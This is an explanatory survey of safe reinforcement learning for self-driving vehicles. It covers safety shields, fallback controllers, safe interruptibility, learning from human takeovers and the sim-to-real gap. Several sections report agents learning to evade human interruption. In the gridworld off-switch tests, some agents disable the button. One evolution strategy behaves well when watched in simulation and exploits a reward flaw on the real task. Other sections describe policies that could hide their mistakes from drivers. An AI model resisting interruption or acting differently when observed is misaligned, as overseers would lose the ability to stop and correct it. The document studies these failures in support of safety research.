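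One shield checks several steps ahead. If the policy would run into danger, the software makes a temporary copy of the policy's value estimates for nearby states and updates the copy in simulation with the shield on. The robot then takes the safe action with the best updated estimate. In small grid worlds, even a short look ahead was often enough to find the best route, and the method worked without retraining when the layout changed. The argument that it finds the best safe behaviour depends on a complete model and surroundings that don't change, so it doesn't cover traffic.

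Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used a second learned policy to adjust the shield while a robot explored. This policy set how strongly the shield avoided each obstacle and how closely it followed the first policy's actions. The robot reached more goals than with a conventional shield and had fewer collisions than with constrained RL. To make the shield adjustable, they replaced the hard limits on distance with penalties, so the shield no longer rules out a collision.

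### A fallback that teaches

When a fallback controller rescues the vehicle, it also produces an example of how to get out of danger. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses these examples for training. Its student is a policy trained by RL, and its teacher is a controller based on a physical model. As in other Simplex designs, a trigger hands control to the teacher before the robot reaches the real safety limits. In *Real-DRL*, this happens at the boundary of a region inside those limits. The teacher steers the robot back into this region, and the student takes over again.

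The software stores the student's experience and the teacher's rescues separately, and the student learns from both. It credits the rescues to the teacher's own actions, which works because the learning algorithm is off-policy. Dangerous moments are rare, so random sampling would mostly pick uneventful ones. Instead, the share of rescues in each training batch is

share = min(1, ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants, and V(s) is 0 at the target state and rises to 1 near the safety limits. With ρ₁ at 1 and ρ₂ at 0, a batch of five contains three rescues when V is 0.6 and only rescues when V reaches 1.

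Mao and colleagues tested this on a real four-legged robot that had trained in simulation. They switched the teacher off in the 1st and 20th episodes, each 15 seconds long, to measure how much the student relied on it. By the 20th, after five minutes of learning, the student could walk safely alone. In a simulated cart-pole task, the teacher rarely intervened after episode 50.

The student also outperformed its teacher. On a simulated course of rough ground with patches of ice, the full system finished in 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 for the teacher alone, and used 19% less energy than the teacher. Four other learning systems fell or hit something on the same course, including two that had a fallback controller but didn't learn from its interventions.

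A single 15-second episode without the teacher is weak evidence that the student had become safe, and the walking robot did not have to deal with traffic. The teacher's guarantee also depends on the error in its physical model staying within a known bound, so the software estimates this error as the robot moves and adjusts the teacher's actions when the error grows too large.

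## Does a learning agent come to avoid or seek interruption?

Unlike a shield, which follows a fixed rule, a person who brakes or sends a stop command uses judgement, and the interruption often reduces the vehicle's reward. A learning agent may therefore learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes is the more important job.

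*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. A brake pedal that works independently of the policy follows this advice, but the policy can still learn where people tend to brake.

### Two routes

Suppose a car can choose between two routes. Route A earns a reward of 10, but on half the trips a supervisor makes the car pull over partway, which cuts the reward to 4. Route B earns 8, and nobody interrupts the car there.

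Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, value route A differently. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max over a of Q(s′, a)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the car actually takes there. Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy.

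Ignoring discounting, carrying on from the middle of route A is worth 10 and pulling over is worth 4. Sarsa averages the two, because the car does each half the time, and values route A at 7. The Sarsa car therefore takes route B, which also avoids its supervisor. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, whichever one the car took, so it still values route A at 10 and the car keeps choosing it. Because Q-learning ignores the interruptions, its car earns 7 on average instead of the 8 it would earn on route B.

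Q-learning's estimate stays at 10 only if the software records the interruption as a changed action. If the software instead records that the car carried on and happened to earn 4, Q-learning's estimate also becomes 7. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than an event in the outside world.

Another remedy is to give the agent extra reward to replace what it loses when interrupted. An extra 6 for each interruption would restore route A's value to 10. But an extra 10 would make an interrupted trip worth 14 and route A worth 12 on average, so the car would prefer route A to a route worth 11 because of the interruptions. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, point out that it is hard to calculate the right amount and attach it to the right states.

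### What "safely interruptible" means

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three quantities. I(s) is the probability that an interruption is called for in state s, π_INT is the policy that the agent follows when interrupted, and θ_t is the probability that it complies at time t. The agent then takes action a with probability

θ_t I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a | s)

where π is its ordinary policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a schedule on which θ_t rises to 1 and the ordinary policy still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. Formally,

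V*_t − V^π_t → 0

where V*_t is the best possible return from the agent's situation at time t, and V^π_t is the return of its ordinary policy from the same situation, both without further interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets the stricter definition and that Sarsa fails even the weaker one. Their counterexample for Sarsa resembles the two routes. The best behaviour is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when interruptions occur at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to choose an alternative worth 1.8. Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change to the update, replacing the action the agent took with one drawn from its ordinary policy. In the two-route example, this restores route A's value to 10.

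They also proved the weaker property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being stopped.

The definition of safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is correct. Suppose the supervisor stops the car on route A because the route passes a school at closing time, which the reward doesn't account for. A safely interruptible car would keep choosing route A. Methods that penalise actions leading to a takeover instead use the interruption as information about the driving.

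Researchers have also studied agents that are uncertain about their own objective. Such an agent can treat a shutdown as evidence that carrying on would have been wrong, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this reason is weaker if the human acts irrationally or the agent is overconfident. It doesn't apply to a driving policy that maximises a fixed reward, because such a policy has no uncertainty about its objective.

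### How often a person can interrupt

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If a supervisor stopped every trip on route A and the car always complied, it would never find out that the full route earns 10. Compliance therefore has to start below 100%. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient is

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

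where ε is the probability of exploring at random, n is the number of visits to the state so far, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 1 and a supervisor who tries to interrupt every time, the agent explores freely on its nth visit with probability 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n. This probability shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action.

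On this schedule, the agent has a 10% chance of ignoring a stop command on its 100th visit to a state and a 1% chance on its 10,000th. That is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road. But the schedule is designed for the worst case, a supervisor who brakes every time in a particular situation. In the two-route example, the supervisor lets half the trips continue, so the car sees both outcomes even if it always complies.

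The proofs also assume a finite table of states, but driving policies are usually neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, are easy to make safely interruptible. Many driving studies use one such method, PPO.

### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the theory with a simulated robot crossing a small warehouse. The robot earned 50 points for reaching its goal and lost one point per step. Its path led through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held it until the episode ended. It could take a longer path to step on a button that disabled the interruption.

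They trained two algorithms for a million steps with 20 random seeds each and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is off-policy, ignored it, but only after the team changed its code to learn from the action the robot carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

The on-policy/off-policy explanation is incomplete. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the test with four algorithms. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa left the off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so the difference in their behaviour comes from which next action the update uses. An evolution strategy has no such update. It tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward,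 so behaviour that reduces interruptions and raises reward will spread.

In another of their tests, a supervisor checked the policy in simulation before letting it act for real. The reward had a flaw that the policy could exploit in both settings, and the supervisor aborted the real task if it saw this happen in simulation. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning's policy tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept aborting the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious. A driving policy could likewise come to behave well only in simulation if its developers use the results of simulated safety checks to select or retrain it.

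Ignoring interruptions has a drawback too. In a third test, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored changes to their actions whatever the cause. A car trained this way could learn to drive as if its worn brakes were sound. Engineers can avoid this by logging faults and interruptions differently. The log should contain the action the policy commanded when there is a fault, so that the algorithm treats the weak braking as part of the environment, and the action the car carried out when there is an interruption.

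### When someone brakes in the car ahead

Interrupting one car can also distort what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn as they drive. They earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for getting too close to the car in front.

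Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid it will hit him. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by tailgating, and learns to do it. Adam's brakes still work, but he can't use them safely when he needs to slow down for snow.

Q-learning in both cars wouldn't solve this, because Adam's braking changes his own car's action but is part of the environment for Bob's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, a definition for several agents. It requires enough exploration, and an agent's updates must not depend on how likely interruptions are, given the current state, the agent's action and all the agents' current estimates. They proved that Q-learning can satisfy this definition if every agent observes all the others' actions, but not if each observes only its own.

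El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending every agent a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, and deleting those steps from the training data. Bob's car then learns only from the steps in which Adam's car drove itself, when tailgating brings a penalty and no benefit. The researchers proved that this restores safe interruptibility.

The signal is easy to provide in a simulator, but on a public road most drivers who brake send no message explaining why. Deletion also discards a larger share of the data as the number of agents grows. If 50 simulated cars learn together and people interrupt each one independently on 2% of steps, only 36% of steps are free of interruptions.

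### Feeding the agent simulated experience

Riedl and Harrison proposed hiding the interruption from the agent. When somebody presses the stop button, the software switches the agent from the real sensors and controls to a simulation, while a person drives the real machine by remote control. The agent continues to collect reward in the simulation, so it gains nothing by avoiding the button.

Returning to reality is harder, because the real machine may be somewhere else. A frozen copy of the policy first drives the machine back to a state with the highest reward seen so far. Meanwhile, the original policy continues to learn in the simulation, and it takes over once the machine arrives.

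Riedl and Harrison tested this with a Q-learning agent in a small grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere, over 1,000 steps. Interruptions moved it away from the work cell.

| Set-up | Score the agent received | Disabled the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
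| Interruptions during training, with simulation | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an immediate return to reality | 9,758 | No |

The score of 9,967 with simulation includes simulated reward. The real agent spent 263 steps away from the work cell, which would have lowered its score by about 2,900 points. The staged return also matters more than the table shows. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the work cell, the agent with an immediate return disabled the button every time, while the agent with a staged return never did.

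The simulation has to match reality closely. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in simulation than in reality, or to seek it if the task is easier. A small grid is simple to match, but a car would need convincing camera and lidar data for a busy street from the moment of the takeover.

Some critics, including Arnold and Scheutz in *The “big red button” is too late*, object that the method fools the agent and sends it into "an illusory realm of action". For a car, this is a practical problem. If a person brakes for a child and the simulation shows an empty crossing, the training data will record that driving on was fine.

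False beliefs can also distort decisions more generally. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) notes that an agent certain that an event cannot happen would bet against it at any odds. A car that treats takeovers as impossible has no reason to leave a driver enough time to take over safely. Q-learning can create a similar problem even without false sensor data, because it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged that interruptions announced in advance, which the agent should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

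Arnold and Scheutz argue more broadly that a stop button, even with safe interruptibility, helps only if someone recognises the danger in time. They would rather test the system's decisions continuously in simulation while it operates.

### Handing back control to a policy with memory

An interruption can affect a policy even after training has ended, if the policy has a memory. A recurrent network maintains an internal state that summarises its past observations. During an override, the network still updates this state, but the observations now come from manoeuvres it didn't select.

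Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied this question with a simulated drone. It had to cross a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. It could detect at most three of them, and their positions were often outdated. It received the direction of its destination for only five steps in every 45. A policy without memory reached its destination in about 10% of flights, even when there were only three other aircraft.

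They flew each test twice from the same start and with the same random seed, once with an override and once without. The main tests used overrides of one or two seconds and 500 pairs of flights per setting. To avoid blaming the policy for a bad override, they left out pairs with a collision during the override or in the first 1.5 seconds afterwards. With an ordinary recurrent policy, the interrupted flight later crashed and the uninterrupted one did not in 15% of pairs. In 23% of pairs, only the uninterrupted flight reached its destination.

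An override changes the drone's position as well as its memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the team copied the memory from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted twin, without changing the twin's position or current observation. This raised the collision rate by 4.6%, so the altered memory can cause crashes by itself. It leads to different commands and therefore different observations, which keep the memory from recovering.

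Long overrides did the most harm. In a separate test, a single two-second override turned a successful flight into a failure in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four half-second overrides. The usual remedy for chattering is to keep the fallback controller in charge for longer. That may reduce switching, but these results suggest it could also leave a recurrent policy less able to drive when it regains control.

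Clearing the memory at handback made matters worse, because it also removed useful information. It was more effective to give the network two extra inputs: the action it had last proposed, and a flag showing whether something had overridden that action. Conrad and colleagues built three networks that use these inputs in different ways:

| Policy | Crashed only when interrupted | Reached destination only when not interrupted |
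|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 15% | 23% |
| Networks with override inputs | 4–6% | 7–14% |

The ordinary network had also trained with random overrides, so experience of interruptions was not enough. The new networks flew at least as well as the ordinary one when nobody interrupted them. When a human operator interrupted, about 65% of the ordinary network's flights failed because of the interruption, compared with 21% to 25% for the new networks. This test had only one operator and 40 flights per network. When the override triggered every time another aircraft came too close, one of the three new designs was hardly better than the ordinary network.

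The simulation was two-dimensional, and a drone among slow aircraft is very different from a car in traffic. Still, a driving policy with memory is exposed to the same problem whenever a person or a fallback controller takes over for a few seconds and then returns control.

### Policies that no longer learn on the road

If developers freeze a policy's weights before release, the policy cannot learn from interruptions on the road. Orseau and Armstrong noted that an optimal policy remains safely interruptible if people start interrupting it only after training. When interruptions began after training in Riedl and Harrison's grid, the agent never disabled the button, even though it was interrupted 50 times in a trial.

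But developers can train the next version on driving logs, which contain the interruptions. Suppose half the logged trips on route A earned 10 and half earned 4. An algorithm that learns from the recorded totals will value the route at 7, and the next version will avoid it. An algorithm that uses Q-learning's target can still value it at 10 if the log shows where the supervisor made the car pull over.

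Deleting the interrupted trips can be worse. Suppose a car passes a junction 1,000 times, a child runs out on 20 of them, and the safety driver brakes each time. Without those 20 trips, the log contains no children running out at that junction. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof applies to deletion only if an interruption gives no information about what happens next beyond what the recorded state and action already give. This condition fails when the driver brakes for a child that the sensors missed.

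If the developers keep the 20 trips, they still can't tell from the log what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked. This is the exploration problem again, since no algorithm can learn the result of an action that nobody allowed. A simulator can replay the scene without the braking, but the result is only as accurate as its model of the car and the child.

Choosing between versions can also reward avoidance. If a company always keeps the version with the fewest takeovers, it is running a slow evolution strategy, the type of algorithm that disabled the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's test. The version it keeps may drive better, or it may get into situations in which people are reluctant to intervene. Comparing versions on the same routes would prevent the company from choosing one merely because it avoids places where drivers tend to brake, but would not reveal a car that, like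 Bob's, discourages braking by following too closely.

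## Can a car learn from the human who takes over?

Being stopped does not change a safely interruptible agent's preferences. This discards information, since a driver who takes the wheel has often seen the car do something wrong. Other methods train the policy directly on takeovers, and the first full-sized car to learn to drive by deep RL used one of these methods.

### Distance before a takeover

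Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a driving policy in a Renault Twizy, a two-seater electric car, on 250 metres of private road. The policy received an image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the return reflected the distance covered before a takeover.

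The table shows the best result for each policy.

| Policy | Training | Takeovers on the test drive |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| RL from camera pixels | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
| RL from a compressed image | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

The algorithm was off-policy, like Q-learning, but it still learned to avoid takeovers because of how the software recorded them. Its target was

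r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′, π(s′))

where d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, driving on at a steady speed v is worth 10v, while a step that ends in a takeover is worth only v. The log recorded each takeover as the end of the drive rather than as a changed action, which Q-learning would have ignored.

Some takeovers had nothing to do with the policy, for example when another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then give an "undo" command to delete the episode and restore the earlier version of the model. Kendall and colleagues also foresaw that a car with this reward might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, and that the training signal would weaken as takeovers became rare.

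### Why rewarding the driver's actions backfires

Ending the episode also throws away the driver's correction. A simple way to use it is to give the agent a reward of +1 for every step the human drives. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried this in a preliminary experiment in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. The agent learned to behave badly all the time so that the human would always be in control. They could not balance this with a reward of −1 for the overruled action, because the usual update requires the state that follows an action, and the car never carried out the overruled one.

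In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Li, Peng and Zhou found a similar problem in a driving simulator with a real person at the wheel. Their method, HACO, teaches the agent to prefer the human's actions and separately penalizes it for causing a takeover. Without that penalty, the agent drove straight toward the edge of the road. With a fixed penalty for each takeover, it never left the starting point. Neither version ever reached its destination in testing, though the team trained each only once.

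The full version of HACO makes the cost depend on how much the two actions differ:

cost = 1 − (a_policy · a_human) / (‖a_policy‖ ‖a_human‖)

This is 0 if both actions point in the same direction, for example if both are braking without steering, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The resulting policy reached 83% of its destinations in unfamiliar scenes without human help. Training took about 50 minutes and involved about 30 safety violations, compared with more than 2,700 for the best conventional RL algorithm tested.

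### Labels in place of rewards

Proxy value propagation, which Peng and colleagues first presented in 2023, needs no reward. A person watches the car and holds down a button to take over. While the policy drives, the software stores each state, the policy's action and the next state in one buffer. During a takeover, the car carries out only the human's action, but a second buffer stores both that action and the one the policy proposed.

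The software then trains a value estimate Q on the second buffer by minimising

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_policy) + 1)²

This pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the overruled action towards −1. To reach states without labels, it also minimises

(Q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))²

on both buffers. This is the Q-learning update with the reward removed. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. Half of every training batch comes from each buffer, because the human's steps would otherwise become too rare to have much effect.

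Suppose a car drifts towards the kerb and the driver steers left. In that state, steering left is labelled with a value of +1 and carrying on with −1. The step before has no label, so its target is γ times the best value available next, or 0.99 if γ is 0.99. The target for the step before that is about 0.98. The −1 doesn't spread back to earlier steps, because the maximum always picks the better action. The car therefore learns how to correct its course near the kerb, but not necessarily to stay away from it. In versions for continuous steering, the target uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one, so a −1 can spread back until the policy has learned the correction.

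In simulated traffic, a car trained with the method reached 86% of destinations after 40,000 steps, or roughly an hour of training. Without the second formula, it reached 22%. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applied a version of the method to two real robots, which learned within 15 minutes to navigate safely and to follow a person.

### A test on a university campus

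Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *From Learning to Mastery* to train a full policy on a real vehicle. Their algorithm, H-DSAC, estimates a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single value, so it also represents how uncertain the return is. The labels become distributions concentrated at +1 and −1.

The vehicle drove on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Conventional software detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distances around the vehicle. The policy received these distances, the vehicle's speed, its position and heading within the lane, and the next 30 checkpoints with driving instructions. It chose an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

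For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. Takeovers then became less frequent until about step 50,000, when the team added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles and the rate rose sharply. The rate was falling again by step 60,000. By step 80,000, after a little over two hours of driving, the vehicle could complete the training route without a takeover. It also drove on a route it had not trained on, where it passed a stationary vehicle and handled a busy junction.

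The team compared H-DSAC with other methods only in simulation:

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by the human | Destinations reached | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 83% | 0.31 |
| Proxy value propagation | 50,000 | 15,700 | 80% | 0.65 |
| DSAC, without a human | 1,000,000 | 0 | 77% | 0.47 |
| SAC, without a human | 1,000,000 | 0 | 73% | 1.00 |

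The three-point lead over proxy value propagation is within the variation between runs, but the difference in crashes is clearer. Both methods crashed about 30 times during training, compared with more than 7,000 times for the methods without a human.

The campus test shows that such training is feasible, but it provides little evidence about how safe the trained vehicle is. It involved one vehicle and one training route. Li, Wang and colleagues published the takeover rate only as a curve and didn't report the number of test drives. The driver also decided when to take over, so the rate could have fallen partly because the driver came to trust the vehicle more.

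### Avoiding the danger or avoiding the driver

One of Peng and colleagues' goals is to reduce human interventions. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) make this the only objective by giving a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action. Safe interruptibility, by contrast, requires that the agent not learn to avoid interruptions.

In the two-route example, where a supervisor sometimes makes the car pull over on route A, a safely interruptible car keeps choosing that route. A car trained with RLIF would switch to route B. With proxy value propagation, the car would choose route A and pull over without being told to, because pulling over has a label of +1 and nothing on route B has a label. Both changes are sensible if the supervisor stops the car because of children outside a school, but neither is sensible if the supervisor only wanted to let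 a passenger out.

A takeover usually requires a problem and a person who notices it. A policy can therefore reduce takeovers by driving better or by making its mistakes harder to notice, and a training signal based only on takeovers rewards both equally.

To adapt to the supervisor, a policy needs information that predicts when a person will step in. A cabin camera or a sensor for hands on the wheel would provide it directly. The policies in the Twizy and the Tianjin vehicle received no such data, but location can substitute for it, because a policy on a fixed route could learn where the driver tends to intervene. The override flag that Conrad and colleagues gave their drone's network creates a similar risk if training continues, because a network with memory could infer from it how strict the current supervisor is.

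A policy's ability to avoid supervision also depends on which actions it controls. One that controls only steering and acceleration can't disable the brake pedal, but it can influence whether the driver uses it. Bob's car discouraged braking by following closely, and a car could also drift out of its lane too slowly for the driver to notice. A policy that also chose the route or controlled the driver's alerts would have more ways to avoid supervision.

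None of these studies reported a policy that hid its mistakes from the driver. HACO's failures were easy to see because the agent either forced takeovers or stayed still. The simulated tests also removed the human and counted crashes and arrivals, so a policy that had only learned to avoid takeovers would have scored badly. The campus test had no such independent measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording what triggered each takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome.

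Peng and colleagues derived a limit on how often undesired actions occur during training:

expected discounted number of undesired actions ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

κ is an upper bound on how often the policy does something undesired and the human fails to intervene, ε is an upper bound on the human's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps the human drives. With κ at 0.001, ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 0.4 when the human drives 30% of the time and 0.12 when the human drives 2%. Mistakes the human misses account for 0.1 of each figure. The proof treats κ as fixed, but a policy that learned which mistakes go unnoticed would increase it.

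### Late and needless takeovers

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

Delay can also cause training to penalize the wrong action. By the time the driver reacts, the policy may already have started to brake. HACO's variable cost helps because it compares the directions of the two actions, so it is zero when both are braking. But it ignores their size, so it is also zero when the policy brakes gently and the driver makes an emergency stop. Proxy value propagation labels the policy's proposals −1 throughout a takeover, even if they match the driver's actions. When they match, the same action is labeled both +1 and −1, and the best fit is 0.

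RLIF avoids copying poor corrections by learning only from their timing. In a simulated task where a robot hand rotates a pen, the supervisor itself achieved about 40% of the reference score. RLIF reached 81%, compared with 60% for a method that imitates the corrections. However, the simulated supervisor was much better at judging when to intervene than at doing the task. When interventions came at random, RLIF's average across three skill levels fell from 78% to 35%.

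In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair takeover data from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They collected 11,162 recordings, each covering 30 seconds before and after a takeover. About 36% of the original takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, so many may have involved no danger.

Their software shifts each driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. It also generates variations of the model's own plans, in case the takeover was unnecessary. A separate network scores these paths, since an earlier swerve can lead off the road. If the best path scores clearly higher than the recorded one, it replaces it as the training example. About a third of the examples from the six seconds before a takeover were replaced this way. The driving model then learns offline to imitate the chosen paths, so this is not RL on the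 road.

The team tested the results in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Model | All scenes | Another vehicle cuts in | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.9% | 86.9% | 40.8% |
| After imitating the recorded drives | 75.3% | 84.9% | 38.8% |
| After imitating the refined paths | 81.6% | 92.7% | 51.0% |

Direct imitation improved the overall success rate but made the model slightly worse in two kinds of scene. The refined paths improved both. Other traffic replayed its recorded movements, so the test can't show how people would have reacted to the new driving.

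### What the driver has to do

These methods need a person who pays attention throughout training and usually makes good corrections. In the HACO tests, the human drove 28% of the steps. Frequent short takeovers taught the agent more than occasional long ones, with success rates of 83% and 40%, but they demand more of the driver. The drivers usually slowed the car to get it out of trouble, and the trained policy drove slowly and yielded often at junctions.

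Unpredictable driving makes a car harder to supervise. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to their policy's actions, its success rate in the CARLA simulator fell from 73% to 20%. Participants reported that the car swayed and that they struggled to respond when it suddenly veered. H-DSAC also uses a random policy, but Li, Wang and colleagues did not report how tiring it was to supervise.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, reduced guesswork by showing the supervisor the car's predicted path, so the person can intervene before the danger is close. The software also applies each correction to several predicted states further along that path. In three simulated tasks, the policy learned faster than with proxy value propagation. The number of states matters, because a gentle swerve that clears a cyclist from 20 metres away is too weak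 from five.

Peng and colleagues limited each session to an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest. That limit becomes harder to work within as the policy improves, because the driver has to watch for longer to catch each remaining mistake. An automatic supervisor, which researchers have tried on a model car, doesn't get tired, but it can only correct the mistakes that its sensors and rules detect.

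## How much of the safety shown in simulation survives on a real vehicle?

A simulator can give the policy the exact position of every vehicle, and a simulated car responds predictably to commands. A real vehicle works from camera or lidar data, and its brakes and steering respond with delays. Engineers call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The gap also affects safety layers, because their proofs rely on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

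### Four parts of the gap

Sensing errors affect every later step. If the perception software places a parked car half a metre too far to the left, the policy plans its path around the wrong spot. A safety layer that uses the same data will approve the plan.

Vehicles also differ in how they respond to the same command. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved a policy from a simulated car with a wheelbase of 2.875 m to a van with a wheelbase of 3.67 m. With the front wheels at 16°, the simulated car turns in a circle with a radius of 10 m, and the van in one with a radius of almost 13 m. If the simulation leaves out a braking delay of 0.2 s, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 4 m more to stop than the simulation predicts.

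Simulated road users follow recordings or simple rules. In the nuPlan test of Guan and Li's correction, for example, the other vehicles couldn't react to the car. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) designed a controller to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. They simulated human drivers with a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. The formula doesn't include lane changes, so they added a separate model, based on motorway data, of how often drivers cut in or leave the lane. They used this model only to evaluate the controller, which smoothed traffic less when other cars could change lanes.

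A policy can fail on unfamiliar roads even in a simulator. Huang and colleagues trained their policy in one simulated town. In four other towns it succeeded on at most 10% of routes, even with the simulator's perfect observations. The cause was the narrow training. In the self-play experiments described earlier, practising on thousands of maps greatly reduced collisions.

### Preparing a policy for a van

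The original policy in *Sim2Real-AD* drove in the CARLA simulator. It received a perfect bird's-eye view with separate layers for features including the road, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians, and controlled the steering and throttle directly. A real van has no such view, so Huang and colleagues constructed a bird's-eye view from a single front camera. A pre-trained network labels each part of the image, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto flat ground.

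They also changed what the policy controls. It now chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to go, and a conventional controller converts these choices into commands for the particular vehicle. The steering angle, for example, is

δ = arctan(Lκ)

where L is the distance between the axles and κ is the curvature of the path, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. Adapting the controller to the van took about 30 minutes and no training data.

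Changing the view and the controls at the same time made training unstable, so the team trained the policy for a million steps with the new controls and the perfect view, then for another half a million with the camera view. The table shows how often each version succeeded on test routes in the town where it had trained.

| Version, all in simulation | Success |
|---|---|
| Perfect view, direct control | 57% |
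| Perfect view, new controls | 37% |
| Camera view, new controls (the version for the van) | 27% |
| Camera view, direct control, no retraining | 20% |

The whole drop in success rate from 57% to 27% occurred in the simulator. It came from giving the policy inputs and outputs that a real van can provide, and doesn't include any effect of real cameras or roads. The benefit of the extra training is uncertain, because the difference between 27% and 20% is two drives in 30. Of the 30 drives with the version for the van, 8 succeeded, 9 ended in a collision and 13 ended when the car ran a red light.

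The view from the camera was inaccurate. Across 200 images, it marked 51% of the area as road, compared with 31% in the simulator's own view. For lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, it overlapped with the correct positions by less than 1%. Small objects are hard to match exactly, so the van may still have detected them despite the low overlap. A policy can also adapt to errors that occur consistently in training, but a safety layer that calculates a stopping distance needs the obstacle's actual position.

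### A guarantee with little force

Huang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much return the policy could lose on the road:

road return ≥ simulated return − C₁ε_view − C₂ε_path − 2R_max·δ_view / (1 − γ)²

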